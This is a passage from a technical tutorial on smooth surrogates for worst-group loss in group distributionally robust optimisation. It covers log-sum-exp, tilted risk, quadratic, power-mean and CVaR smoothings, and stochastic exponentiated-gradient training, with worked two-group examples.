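If two groups' losses differ by 0.1, the ratio of their softmax weights is 1.1 at η = 1, 2.7 at η = 10 and about 22,000 at η = 100. The same η can weight the groups almost equally early in training, when their losses differ by 0.01, and give almost all the weight to one group once the losses differ by 1.

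If we add the same constant c to every group loss, the surrogate rises by c and the weights stay the same. Adding constants c_g that differ between groups changes the weights, because it multiplies group g's weight by exp(η c_g) before normalisation. For example, the version with data shares is R_η with (log p_g)/η added to each group's loss.

Multiplying every loss by a positive number a has the same effect on the weights as multiplying η by a. Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural units multiplies every loss by 1.44, so η must be divided by 1.44 to keep the weights unchanged. For a text model, summing the loss over 100 words instead of averaging it affects the weights like multiplying η by 100. Values of η from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers define the loss in the same way.

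The surrogate does not amplify errors in the measured losses. If every L_g changes by at most δ, then Z changes by a factor of at most exp(ηδ) in either direction, so R_η changes by at most δ. Asadi and Littman prove this property for the version with 1/m. The weights are more sensitive, because an error of δ in one group's loss multiplies that group's weight relative to the others by exp(ηδ). This matters when small batches make the losses noisy.

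### A similar formula with a different gradient

A programmer who has computed the softmax weights may be tempted to minimise the weighted average of the losses,

W_η(θ) = Σ_g q_g(θ) L_g(θ).

This is not the log-sum-exp surrogate. It leaves out the entropy term, so W_η = R_η − H(q)/η. The envelope argument does not apply to it either, because the softmax weights do not maximise the weighted loss alone. If we differentiate W_η completely, including the weights, the coefficient on ∇L_g is

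q_g [1 + η(L_g − W_η)],

as Whitehouse and colleagues show with the quotient rule. These coefficients sum to one, but any group whose loss is more than 1/η below the weighted average has a negative one.

Take the two-group example at the ERM solution, θ = 0.1, with η = 2. The losses are 0.01 and 1.01, the softmax weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the weighted average is 0.89. The coefficients are then

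0.119 × [1 + 2(0.01 − 0.891)] ≈ −0.09 for group 1, and
0.881 × [1 + 2(1.01 − 0.891)] ≈ 1.09 for group 2.

In the example, raising group 1's loss from 0.01 to 0.11 lowers W_η from 0.891 to 0.882, so a descent step on W_η would treat the increase as an improvement, although no group is better off. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (2026) explains that raising a low value gives it more weight, and since it is still low, it pulls the average down. The surrogate R_η rises from 1.073 to 1.086 under the same change.

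Whitehouse and colleagues bound this distortion by proving that no coefficient is larger in absolute value than 1 + log m, which is about 2.4 for four groups. They choose W_η for their estimates because it equals the maximum when all the values tie. As a training objective, W_η has the further drawback that it can be non-convex even when every group loss is convex. For group losses of 0 and θ, it equals θ/(1 + exp(−ηθ)). As θ decreases from zero, this function falls below zero and then rises back towards it without reaching it, which no convex function can do.

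Asadi and Littman found a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm repeatedly updates its estimate of how good each action is. In an example with two states and two actions, updates that used the weighted average at a sharpness of 16.55 had two fixed points, and the learning algorithm kept moving between them. Updates that used mellowmax had only one fixed point.

Treating the weights as constants in code fixes this. Most deep-learning libraries have a function for it, often called something like "detach" or "stop gradient". With q fixed, differentiating Σ_g q_g L_g gives Σ_g q_g ∇L_g, which is the gradient of R_η. At θ = 0.1 and η = 2, this gradient is −1.56. Differentiating through the weights instead gives −1.98, which is steeper than the slope of either group loss.

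Code that treats the weights as constants therefore minimises R_η even if it prints W_η during training. W_η can rise while R_η falls, and a numerical gradient check against W_η will fail even though the training is correct. Using a library's log-sum-exp function with automatic differentiation avoids this confusion.

### Curvature

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how fast the gradient changes as θ moves. Differentiating Σ_g q_g ∇L_g with the product rule gives one part from the group gradients and one from the weights. Since log q_g = η L_g − η R_η, the gradient of q_g is η q_g (∇L_g − ∇R_η). The Hessian is therefore

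∇²R_η = Σ_g q_g ∇²L_g + η Σ_g q_g (∇L_g − ∇R_η)(∇L_g − ∇R_η)ᵀ.

The first sum is the weighted mean of the group Hessians. The second is η times the weighted covariance of the group gradients, because ∇R_η is their weighted mean. Along any direction, the curvature of the surrogate is therefore the weighted average of the groups' curvatures plus η times the weighted variance of their slopes.

A variance is never negative, so the surrogate is convex whenever the group losses are. The extra curvature is appreciable only where the group gradients differ and more than one group has substantial weight.

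Popoviciu's inequality says that a variable confined to an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the interval's squared length. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) uses it to bound the curvature of log-sum-exp for linear functions. For group losses that have curvature of at most β themselves, the same argument gives a bound of

β + (η/4) × max over g, h of ‖∇L_g − ∇L_h‖².

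The bound grows in proportion to η, and so does the true maximum curvature when η is large, as Li and colleagues prove for strongly convex losses. Near a kink, the surrogate's slope must change by a fixed amount, mainly where the leading losses are within a few multiples of 1/η of each other. A larger η makes this region narrower, so the same change in slope happens over a shorter distance and the curvature rises.

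### The two-group example, smoothed

In the two-group example, the gradient of R_η is 2θ q_1 + 2(θ − 1) q_2 = 2(θ − q_2). The surrogate's minimiser is therefore the point at which θ equals the softmax weight of group 2:

θ = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(1.2 − 2θ))).

This equation has no closed-form solution but is easy to solve numerically. The slopes of the two losses always differ by 2, so the curvature is 2 + 4η q_1 q_2, which is at most 2 + η. On a convex function, gradient descent with a constant step size is guaranteed to converge if the step is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The table shows these quantities, along with the minimiser of the version that uses the data shares of 90% and 10%.

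| Sharpness η | Minimiser θ | Worst-group loss there | Bound on curvature | Limit on step size | Minimiser with data shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.445 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.418 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.374 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.492 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.362 | 102 | 0.02 | 0.587 |
| Exact worst-group loss | 0.600 | 0.360 | none (kink) | none | 0.600 |

The minimiser stays below 0.6 because the softmax gives group 2 more weight than group 1 only if group 2 has the higher loss. At θ = 0.6 the two losses tie, so the softmax weights are equal, but the optimality condition for the exact problem requires weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if the surrogate's solution gives two groups weights q_g and q_h, their losses differ by log(q_g/q_h)/η. At η = 10 the weights are 0.417 and 0.583, so the losses differ by 0.034.

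The guarantee from the bounds is loose here. At η = 10 it allows a worst-group loss up to 0.069 above the optimum, while the actual excess is 0.014. At η = 1 it allows an excess of 0.69, while the actual excess is 0.058.

With data shares, the minimiser moves from the ERM solution of 0.1 towards 0.6 as η rises, and the worst-group loss falls while the average loss rises. Li and colleagues prove that the solution always changes this way for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Even at η = 10, however, the minimiser is only 0.492, which is no better for group 2 than the solution of 0.5 given by fixed equal weights.

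The smooth surrogate removes the oscillation from the previous section if the step size is small enough for the chosen η. With η = 10 and a step size of 0.1, θ goes from 0.10 through 0.28, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.585 to 0.583, where it stays. With η = 100, a step size of 0.1 is five times too large, and θ oscillates much as it did on the worst-group loss.

### Accuracy against smoothness

To bring the worst-group loss within ε of the optimum, one can split the error equally between smoothing and optimisation. Setting η = 2(log m)/ε keeps the smoothing error to at most ε/2, and the algorithm then has to minimise the surrogate to within ε/2. A smaller ε therefore requires a larger η, which increases the surrogate's curvature and calls for smaller steps.

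The exchange is still worthwhile when the losses are convex and smooth. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) compares the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε. For convex functions with kinks in general, methods that use only one subgradient at a time need a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 1/ε². An accelerated gradient method, which adds a form of momentum, can minimise the surrogate in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε. Ignoring constants, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many steps at the 1/ε² rate and 10 times as many at the 1/ε rate. The general lower bound does not apply to the surrogate because each step uses the losses and gradients of all the groups. This is practical with four groups and a small dataset, but large-scale training has to estimate these quantities from small batches.

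The same work proves that no smooth approximation of the maximum improves on log-sum-exp by more than a small constant factor when distance is measured by the largest change in any input. For Euclidean distance, *The Optimal Smoothings of Sublinear Functions and Convex Cones* (2025) constructs a smoothing that reduces the bound on the number of steps by a factor of √(log m), though not for every problem. That factor is about 1.2 for four groups and 2.6 for a thousand, so with only a few groups there is little reason to give up the simpler formula.

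For neural networks these rates are only a rough guide, because the losses are not convex and their curvature changes during training. People usually choose η by trial. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) used validation data to choose it from eight values between 0.1 and 200. None of these values needed more than twice as many iterations as ERM, which suggests that the extra curvature was manageable in those experiments.

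### Computing the surrogate without overflow

Computing R_η directly from its formula can cause overflow, because the exponentials can exceed the largest number the machine can store. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) reports that exp(x) overflows when x is above about 11 in half precision, 89 in single and 710 in double. With η = 100, a group loss of 0.9 is enough to cause overflow in single precision, and with η = 10, a loss of 1.2 is enough in half precision.

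The standard solution uses the fact that a constant added to every loss does not change the weights:

1. Compute η L_g for every group and let a be the largest of these values.
2. Compute w_g = exp(η L_g − a) for every group, and their sum s.
3. The surrogate is (a + log s)/η, and the softmax weights are w_g/s.

Every exponent is now zero or negative, so no w_g exceeds 1. The worst group has w_g = 1, so s lies between 1 and m and its logarithm is safe to compute. If a group's loss is far below the worst group's, its w_g may round to zero, but this barely changes the sum. The version with data shares adds log p_g to each η L_g before the first step.

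In the two-group example at θ = 0.1 and η = 100, the direct formula needs exp(101), about 7 × 10⁴³, which exceeds the single-precision maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸. The shifted formula needs only exp(0) and exp(−100) and returns 1.01.

Blanchard and colleagues also examined rounding errors and found that shifting loses essentially no accuracy. Some software instead computes the weights as q_g = exp(η L_g − η R_η), which avoids the division in the third step but tends to be less accurate, because an absolute error in the exponent becomes a relative error in the weight.

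### Tilted empirical risk minimisation

The same function appears in machine learning under the name of tilted empirical risk minimisation. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for single examples:

(1/t) log [(1/n) Σ_i exp(t ℓ_i)],

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and t, the tilt, plays the role of η. This is the version with equal weights, with every example as its own group. The limit t → 0 gives ERM, and the limit t → ∞ gives the loss on the single worst example.

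Li and colleagues also allow a negative tilt, which suppresses outliers by giving less weight to examples with high losses. In one experiment, they predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the target values with random noise. The root-mean-square error on clean test data was 2.83 with ordinary least squares, 1.10 with a tilt of −2, and 1.07 for a model trained only on the clean examples. Group DRO uses a positive tilt, so it gives more weight to whatever has a high loss, including noise.

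Grouped data can be tilted at two levels. A tilt τ combines the example losses within each group into a group loss, and a tilt t combines the group losses, weighted by each group's share of the data. As τ goes to 0, each group loss becomes the plain average L_g, and the objective becomes the log-sum-exp surrogate with data shares as weights. When τ equals t, the objective is the same as tilting individual examples without regard to group.

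These two choices of τ can give very different weights. Suppose group A has four examples with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and group B has four examples with a loss of 1.2 each, so the group averages are 1.0 and 1.2. With t = 1, tilting the averages gives 55% of the weight to group B, which has the higher average loss. Tilting the individual examples gives 81% of the weight to group A, with 77% of the total on the example whose loss is 4.

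Tilting individual examples differs from tilting group averages because the average of exp(tℓ) over a group is larger than exp(t × the average loss) unless all the losses in the group are equal. For a small tilt, tilting individual examples adds about t/2 times the variance within a group to that group's loss. This gives more weight to groups with a few extreme losses, which mislabelled photographs tend to produce. If we tilt the group averages instead, a mislabelled photograph can raise its group's weight only by raising the group's average loss.

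The two tilts can also have opposite signs. A τ of −2 within groups reduces group A's loss from 1.0 to 0.14, because the three well-predicted examples dominate, while a positive t still directs training towards the worst group. Li and colleagues use two-level tilting on data with both noisy labels and rare classes, where it did better than methods designed for such problems. But a negative τ also down-weights examples that are correctly labelled but hard. If most of a group's loss comes from such examples, the tilted loss will understate how poorly the model does on that group.

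## Other smooth surrogates and the weights they give

Entropy is one of many rewards that make the adversary spread its weight. Nesterov (2005), in *Smooth minimization of non-smooth functions*, gave a general recipe, in which one subtracts a penalty d(q) from the inner maximum:

max over q in Δ_m of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) − μ d(q).

The parameter μ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The best q is then unique and changes continuously with the losses. By the envelope argument, the gradient of the surrogate is again Σ_g q_g ∇L_g, evaluated at the best q.

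Suppose d has minimum 0 and maximum D on the simplex. The surrogate then lies below the worst-group loss by at most μD. If d is σ-strongly convex, the weights change by at most 1/(μσ) times the change in the losses. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) uses this property to design network layers. Halving μ halves the bound on the error and doubles the bound on how fast the weights can change with the losses.

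With d(q) = log m + Σ_g q_g log q_g and μ = 1/η, the recipe gives the log-sum-exp surrogate with equal weights inside the logarithm. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Nesterov's work, stress that log-sum-exp is therefore an exact instance of the construction and not a heuristic. They also note that one has to plan the number of steps in advance, because the best μ is inversely proportional to it. A later method of Nesterov's avoids this by lowering μ during the run.

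Every surrogate from this recipe is nondecreasing in each group's loss, because its derivative with respect to L_g is the weight q_g, which is nonnegative. The softmax-weighted average W_η from the previous section lacks this property. Log-sum-exp can also be applied to parts of the list of groups and then to the results, giving the same answer as for the whole list, so several machines could each summarise their own groups in one number. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* proves that, among penalties that are a sum of one term per weight, only entropy allows this.

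### The quadratic penalty

With the penalty (μ/2)‖q‖², where ‖q‖² is the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are

q_g = max(0, (L_g − τ)/μ),

where the threshold τ makes them sum to one. Geometrically, q is the point of the simplex closest to the list of losses divided by μ. There is no closed formula for τ, but sorting the losses makes it easy to find:

1. Sort the losses from highest to lowest.
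2. For each k, compute τ_k = (sum of the k highest losses − μ)/k.
3. Take the largest k for which the k-th highest loss is above τ_k, and set τ = τ_k.

In the two-group example at θ = 0.5, the losses are 0.25 and 0.45. With μ = 0.25, the threshold for k = 2 is (0.70 − 0.25)/2 = 0.225. This is below both losses, so the weights are 0.025/0.25 = 0.1 and 0.225/0.25 = 0.9.

Any group whose loss is at least μ below the worst gets a weight of exactly zero. An algorithm must still compute that group's loss to check this, but it can skip the group's gradient, which usually takes more compute. In the two-group example with μ = 0.25, both groups have positive weight only when θ is between 0.475 and 0.725. Elsewhere the surrogate's gradient equals the worst group's gradient.

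The surrogate lies below the worst-group loss by between μ/(2m) and μ/2. If we subtract the penalty's minimum, μ/(2m), from the penalty, the error is at most (μ/2)(1 − 1/m). (*A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants* (2015), which compares the quadratic and entropy penalties, gives a bound twice as large.) This error stays below μ/2 for any number of groups, whereas the error of log-sum-exp grows with log m.

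The quadratic penalty can still be worse than log-sum-exp when there are many groups, because its curvature can grow with their number. Along any direction, the curvature it adds to the groups' average curvature is 1/μ times the sum of squared deviations of the active groups' slopes from their mean. Log-sum-exp adds η times a weighted variance of the groups' slopes, which does not grow just because there are more groups. Suppose that all m groups tie, half with a slope of +1 and half with a slope of −1. For an error of at most ε, the quadratic penalty adds a curvature of (m − 1)/(2ε) and log-sum-exp adds (log m)/ε. The quadratic penalty therefore adds less curvature with two groups (0.5/ε against 0.69/ε), but more with four (1.5/ε against 1.39/ε) and far more with a thousand (500/ε against 6.9/ε).

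In his lecture slides *Looking into the Black Box*, Nesterov (2012) makes the same comparison for matrix games and warns that "All norms are very important." A norm measures the size of a change. If every group loss changes by 1, the largest change is 1 but the Euclidean length of the change is √m. Log-sum-exp is near-optimal, as described earlier, when size is measured by the largest change. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* notes that with Euclidean length, the best possible error stays bounded for any number of groups. Log-sum-exp's error therefore exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows with the number of groups. Which case is closer to a given training problem depends on how the groups' gradients are related.

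Soma and colleagues use the Tsallis entropy, which is based on the square roots of the weights, in an algorithm that updates the weights step by step. Using −2Σ_g √q_g as the penalty in Nesterov's recipe would give weights of μ²/(τ − L_g)², where τ is now larger than every loss. These weights fall much more slowly than softmax weights as a group's loss drops further below the largest loss. In the two-group example at the ERM solution, where the losses differ by 1, group 1 would get a weight of 0.008 with μ = 0.1, compared with 0.00005 under the softmax with η = 10 and zero under the quadratic penalty with μ = 0.25.

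### The power mean

The power mean of the group losses is

P_p(θ) = ((1/m) Σ_g L_g(θ)^p)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

The power mean P_p of the group losses equals their plain average at p = 1 and approaches the worst-group loss as p grows. Researchers in fair federated learning, who want a shared model to perform similarly on every device, minimise a sum of the devices' losses, each raised to a power p. With equal weights on the devices, this sum has the same minimisers as P_p.

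Differentiating the power mean P_p gives a coefficient of (1/m)(L_g/P_p)^(p−1) on ∇L_g, so the weights are proportional to L_g^(p−1). At θ = 0.5 with p = 4, the cubes of the losses are 0.0156 and 0.0911, so group 2's share of the total weight is 0.85. The coefficients are 0.13 and 0.79, which sum to 0.92. They do not sum to one because the power mean corresponds to an adversary who chooses non-negative weights from a set with a curved boundary, rather than from the simplex with a penalty.

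The logarithm of P_p is the log-sum-exp surrogate (with 1/m inside) applied to the logarithms of the losses, with sharpness p. The weights therefore depend only on ratios of losses. Multiplying both losses by 10 leaves group 2's share at 0.85, while adding 1 to both reduces it to 0.61. Softmax weights depend on differences between losses, so they change when both losses are multiplied by 10 but not when 1 is added to both.

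This matters late in training, when a large network has nearly fitted its data. If two groups have losses of 0.001 and 0.0001, a power mean with p = 4 puts 99.9% of the weight on the first, but a softmax with η = 10 weights them almost equally. The power mean's p therefore does not need retuning as the losses shrink, though the weights may differ greatly between groups whose losses differ too little to matter. If the plain sum Σ_g L_g^p is minimised instead of P_p, the size of the gradient again depends on the scale of the losses. At p = 4, a tenfold fall in all the losses reduces the coefficients on the group gradients a thousandfold.

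The error is also relative, since P_p lies between m^(−1/p) times the worst-group loss and the worst-group loss itself. For four groups this factor is 0.71 at p = 4 and 0.99 at p = 100. If the group losses are non-negative and convex, P_p is convex too. Cross-entropy on class labels is never negative, but an excess loss can be, and the formula then needs some clipping to make sense.

### Conditional value at risk over groups

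When one group is an outlier, every surrogate so far gives it nearly all the weight if it is sharp enough. The cap on the weights described earlier prevents this. With a cap of 1/(ρm), the objective is what people in finance call conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction ρ of the groups. It has an equivalent form that needs no sorting:

CVaR_ρ = min over α of α + (1/(ρm)) Σ_g max(0, L_g − α).

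The minimising value of the extra variable α lies at the boundary between the worst fraction and the rest. For the earlier example with losses of 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and ρ = 0.4, any α between 0.5 and 0.6 gives the minimum of 1.3.

The objective still has kinks, for instance where the second- and third-worst groups change places. To smooth it, one can replace max(0, x) with λ log(1 + exp(x/λ)), which is never smaller and exceeds it by at most λ log 2. This function is called SoftPlus. The surrogate then exceeds CVaR by at most (λ log 2)/ρ, and the weights become

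q_g = (1/(ρm)) / (1 + exp(−(L_g − α)/λ)),

where the best α makes them sum to one. With λ = 0.1, the five groups get weights of 0.50, 0.29, 0.17, 0.03 and 0.005, and the surrogate is 1.35. The outlier has reached the cap and the other half of the weight is spread over the remaining groups, mostly the next two. A softmax with the matching sharpness, η = 10, would give the outlier more than 99.999%.

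One can also keep the entropy penalty and add the cap as a constraint. The weights are then softmax-like, except that any group whose weight would otherwise exceed the cap gets exactly the cap.

### The SoftPlus approximation of log-sum-exp

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, use the same function for a different purpose. They want to minimise log-sum-exp when it has too many terms to compute at every step. For equally weighted groups, their approximation is the minimum over α of

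G(θ, α) = α − 1/η + (1/(ηρm)) Σ_g log(1 + ρ exp(η(L_g(θ) − α))).

Apart from a constant and a shift in α, this is the smoothed CVaR with λ = 1/η. The two uses differ in the choice of parameters. If ρ is fixed and η grows, the minimum over α approaches the average over the worst fraction ρ of the groups. If η is fixed and ρ shrinks to zero, the minimum approaches log-sum-exp.

At the best α, the weights are

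q_g = (1/m) × w_g, with w_g = exp(η(L_g − α)) / (1 + ρ exp(η(L_g − α))).

The factor w_g is the density of the new weights relative to equal weights, and it is always below 1/ρ. Gladin and colleagues replace the Kullback-Leibler penalty in the dual form with one that is infinite when the density exceeds 1/ρ. This cap limits a group's weight to 1/(ρm), which has an effect only if ρ is above 1/m.

Their simplest error bound is for the version with a plain sum, in which ρ replaces ρm. For η = 1 and any ρ between 0 and 1, that version is at most ρ below log-sum-exp. In the notation used here, the bound is ρm/η and holds when ρm is below 1. With four groups, η = 10 and ρ = 0.01, the approximation error is at most 0.004, far less than the 0.14 by which log-sum-exp itself may exceed the worst-group loss.

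The main advantage of the approximating objective G is that we can descend on θ and α together using sampled groups, without sampling bias in its gradients. Log-sum-exp takes the logarithm of a sum over all groups, so a gradient computed from a few sampled groups is biased. In G the sum is outside the logarithm and each term involves only one group. If we draw a group uniformly at random, the gradient of its term is w_g ∇L_g with respect to θ and 1 − w_g with respect to α. Averaged over the draw, these equal the gradients of G.

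This argument requires the exact value of each L_g. In the experiments of Gladin and colleagues, each term is the loss on one training example, which is quick to compute. A group loss in group DRO is an average over up to thousands of examples. Estimating it from a small batch adds noise, and applying a nonlinear function to the noisy estimate reintroduces bias. The method therefore suits very many small groups, or single examples, better than the four groups of Waterbirds.

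Dropping the logarithm also leaves a plain sum over groups, Σ_g exp(η L_g), which has the same minimisers as log-sum-exp, but the coefficients on its gradients can become very large. Gladin and colleagues compared this sum with the SoftPlus version on handwritten digits with a quarter of the labels wrong. In one example, the sum of exponentials diverged at a step size of 0.001 and ran only at 0.0001, while SoftPlus ran at 0.01. With the same settings for the objective and ρ = 0.01, SoftPlus reached a value of 0.50 after 20 passes through the data, compared with 0.81 for the sum of exponentials.

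A small ρ makes the approximation closer but allows coefficients up to 1/ρ, so it requires smaller steps. On a housing-price dataset with 20,640 examples, ρ = 0.1 left a noticeable gap, ρ = 0.00001 slowed training, and ρ = 0.001 worked best. SoftPlus usually beat sampled log-sum-exp gradients with small batches but only matched them with batches of 1,000. On census data with an imbalance between US states, ρ = 0.1 reduced the root-mean-square error in predicted income on the hardest group by about 1.5%, from 75,800 to 74,700, but each epoch took 99 seconds instead of 92.

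### The weights compared

The table applies four surrogates to the two-group example. The shares for the power mean are after normalisation.

| Surrogate | Weight on group 2 at θ = 0.5 | Weight on group 1 at θ = 0.1 | Minimiser θ | Worst-group loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp, η = 10 | 0.88 | 0.00005 | 0.583 | 0.374 |
| Quadratic, μ = 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.580 | 0.376 |
| Power mean, p = 4 | 0.85 | 0.000001 | 0.581 | 0.376 |
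| SoftPlus, η = 10, ρ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.007 | 0.571 | 0.384 |

The first three solutions are almost the same, and all four are close to the exact optimum of 0.360. With two groups and losses of ordinary size, the sharpness matters more than the formula. Changing η from 10 to 1 raises the worst-group loss of the log-sum-exp solution to 0.418, which is a much larger change than any difference between the rows above. The formulas differ more when there are many groups, when one group is an outlier, or when the scale of the losses changes during training.

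In the table below, "added curvature" is what the changing weights contribute on top of the groups' own curvature.

| Surrogate | Weights | Error | Added curvature | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Proportional to exp(η L_g), all positive | At most (log m)/η above the worst-group loss | η times the weighted variance of the slopes | General default, including many groups |
| Quadratic penalty | max(0, (L_g − τ)/μ), some exactly zero | Between μ/(2m) and μ/2 below the worst-group loss | 1/μ times the sum of squared slope deviations in active groups | Few groups with expensive gradients |
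| Power mean | Proportional to L_g^(p−1) | At least m^(−1/p) times the worst-group loss | Proportional to (p − 1)/P_p if loss ratios and slopes are fixed | Non-negative losses whose scale changes |
| Smoothed CVaR | S-shaped in L_g, capped at 1/(ρm) | At most (λ log 2)/ρ above the average of the worst fraction ρ | At most 1/λ times the weighted variance of the slopes | Outlier groups |
| SoftPlus with small ρ | Close to softmax, density capped at 1/ρ | At most ρm/η below log-sum-exp with 1/m inside, if ρm < 1 | Grows as η/ρ in the worst case, for θ and α together | Many small groups or single examples, sampled a few at a time |

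## Stochastic algorithms and their proven convergence rates

The log-sum-exp surrogate's weights depend on the current losses of all groups. Computing these losses exactly would require a full pass through the data before every step, so training on a large dataset has to use estimates from small batches. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds photographs contains only 1.5 waterbirds over land on average, and about 22% of such batches contain none.

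### Bias from small batches

Suppose a batch gives the estimate L_g + e for a group's loss, where the error e is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s². The estimate is right on average, but its exponential is too large:

average of exp(η(L_g + e)) = exp(η L_g + η²s²/2) = exp(η(L_g + ηs²/2)).

The noise has the same effect on this average as raising the group's loss by ηs²/2, so rarely sampled groups appear to have higher losses than they do. For η = 10 and a group whose individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, 64 examples in the batch give an s² of 0.004 and raise the apparent loss by 0.02. With two examples, s² is 0.125 and the apparent loss rises by 0.625, which multiplies the exponential by about 500.

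Dividing by the sum of the exponentials limits the error, because no weight can exceed one. If four groups have equal losses and one group's loss estimate has noise with ηs = 1, that group's average weight is 0.29 instead of 0.25. The same noise lowers a weight that should be 0.9 to an average of 0.87, because the softmax flattens out near one. Both errors are biases, so taking more steps does not average them away.

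With one example per group, the average of exp(ηℓ) is the same as when each example is tilted individually. Mislabelled photographs then regain much of the influence they had lost through averaging within groups.

One remedy is to fill each batch with the same number of examples from every group. If the losses vary equally within all the groups, every exponential is inflated by the same factor on average, and much of the distortion cancels in the softmax. In Waterbirds, however, a quarter of each batch then comes from the same 56 photographs, so each appears about 21 times in every 4,795 draws.

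Another remedy is a running average u_g of each group's loss, updated with every batch:

u_g ← (1 − β) u_g + β × (new estimate).

With β = 0.1 and independent errors, the variance falls to about 5% of s², so the apparent increase shrinks from 0.625 to 0.03, but the average lags behind the current loss by about nine steps.

Compositional optimisation builds a convergence theory on this idea. It treats the surrogate as an outer function, log-sum-exp, of the group losses. At each step, the algorithm evaluates the outer function's derivative at the running averages and multiplies it by gradients from the current batch. The step sizes must let the averages adjust faster than the losses change, so that the bias shrinks during training. Gladin and colleagues credit a 2021 work by Qi and colleagues with applying this approach to robust optimisation with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. They contrast it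 with a 2020 method that averages log-sum-exp over separate batches, where only much larger batches reduce the bias. Their own SoftPlus approximation instead moves the sum outside the logarithm.

### The exponentiated-gradient algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues do not recompute the weights from scratch. Their algorithm stores the weights q and adjusts them a little at each step. It starts from some θ and, usually, equal weights, and then repeats four operations:

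1. Draw a group g uniformly at random, and an example (x, y) from that group.
2. Compute the loss ℓ of the current model on the example and replace q_g with q_g exp(η_q ℓ).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Replace θ with θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ; x, y), using the new weight.

The second and third operations are the exponentiated-gradient update. They give the weights that maximise the estimated weighted loss minus (1/η_q) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old weights. This is the same problem that produced the surrogate with data shares, except that the old weights replace the shares.

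In the fourth operation, the gradient comes from each group with probability 1/m, and the algorithm multiplies it by that group's weight. The average step therefore points approximately along −Σ_g q_g ∇L_g, with the factor 1/m absorbed into the step size.

The table shows three steps on the two-group example, starting from the ERM solution with η_q = 0.5 and η_θ = 0.1. For simplicity, each draw returns the exact group loss.

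| Step | Group drawn | Observed loss | Weight on group 1 | Weight on group 2 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.010 | 0.376 | 0.624 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.846 | 0.288 | 0.712 | 0.311 |

In the first step, group 2's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.505) = 0.828 before normalisation and 0.624 after. The slope of group 2's loss at θ = 0.1 is −1.8, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.624 × 1.8 = 0.112.

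Drawing a group raises its weight whenever the loss is positive, even if that group has the lowest loss. Uniform sampling evens this out over many steps because it draws each group about equally often. If the algorithm drew Waterbirds photographs in proportion to group size, it would draw landbirds over land 62 times as often as waterbirds over land, and the weight of the first group would grow much faster at equal losses.

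The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues selected the groups with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and regard the gradual update as the main improvement. In practice they use small batches and momentum, and training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

### Accumulated losses and current losses

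If the weights start out equal, then after t steps

q_g is proportional to exp(η_q S_g),

where S_g is the sum of all the losses that the algorithm has observed from group g. The algorithm's weights are therefore a softmax of accumulated losses, whereas the log-sum-exp surrogate uses a softmax of current losses.

If the algorithm observes every group at every step, S_g is t times the group's average past loss, so the sharpness is effectively η_q t, which grows with every step. With η_q = 0.01, the sharpness is 1 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. A constant gap of 0.1 between two groups' losses therefore barely affects the weights at first, but later gives the group with the higher loss almost all the weight. If the algorithm observes only one group per step, the same change takes about m times as long.

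Because of this memory, the weights can remain unequal when the losses are equal. At the robust solution of the two-group example, observing both groups multiplies both weights by the same factor, so they stay at the required 0.4 and 0.6. The surrogate's weights are equal at that point, so its minimiser lies slightly to one side.

The memory also makes the weights slow to react. Suppose we start the example from θ = 0.1 with η_θ = 0.1 and η_q = 1, and observe both groups at every step. θ passes 0.6 at the fifth step, making group 1 the worst group, but group 2 still has 93% of the weight. θ therefore keeps rising, reaching 0.79 by the tenth step, where group 1's loss is 0.62. θ then oscillates around 0.6 with shrinking swings. The weights were also unstable in the language-model distillation experiments described later.

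The two kinds of weights agree for a while if the losses barely change. Starting from equal weights, t steps of the algorithm then give the surrogate's weights for η = η_q t. To make the agreement last, the algorithm has to discount older losses progressively, for example by raising each weight to a power γ slightly below one before each update. The weights then approximate the surrogate's with η = η_q/(1 − γ), provided the losses change little over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With η_q = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the equivalent η is 10 and the influence of past losses fades over about 1,000 steps.

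### Why the average of the iterates converges

The convergence proofs treat training as a repeated version of the game between θ and q. In round t, one player chooses θ_t, the other chooses q_t, and the weighted loss is L(θ_t, q_t). A player's regret is how much better it would have done in total with the best single choice in hindsight:

R_θ = Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) − min over θ of Σ_t L(θ, q_t),

R_q = max over q of Σ_t L(θ_t, q) − Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t).

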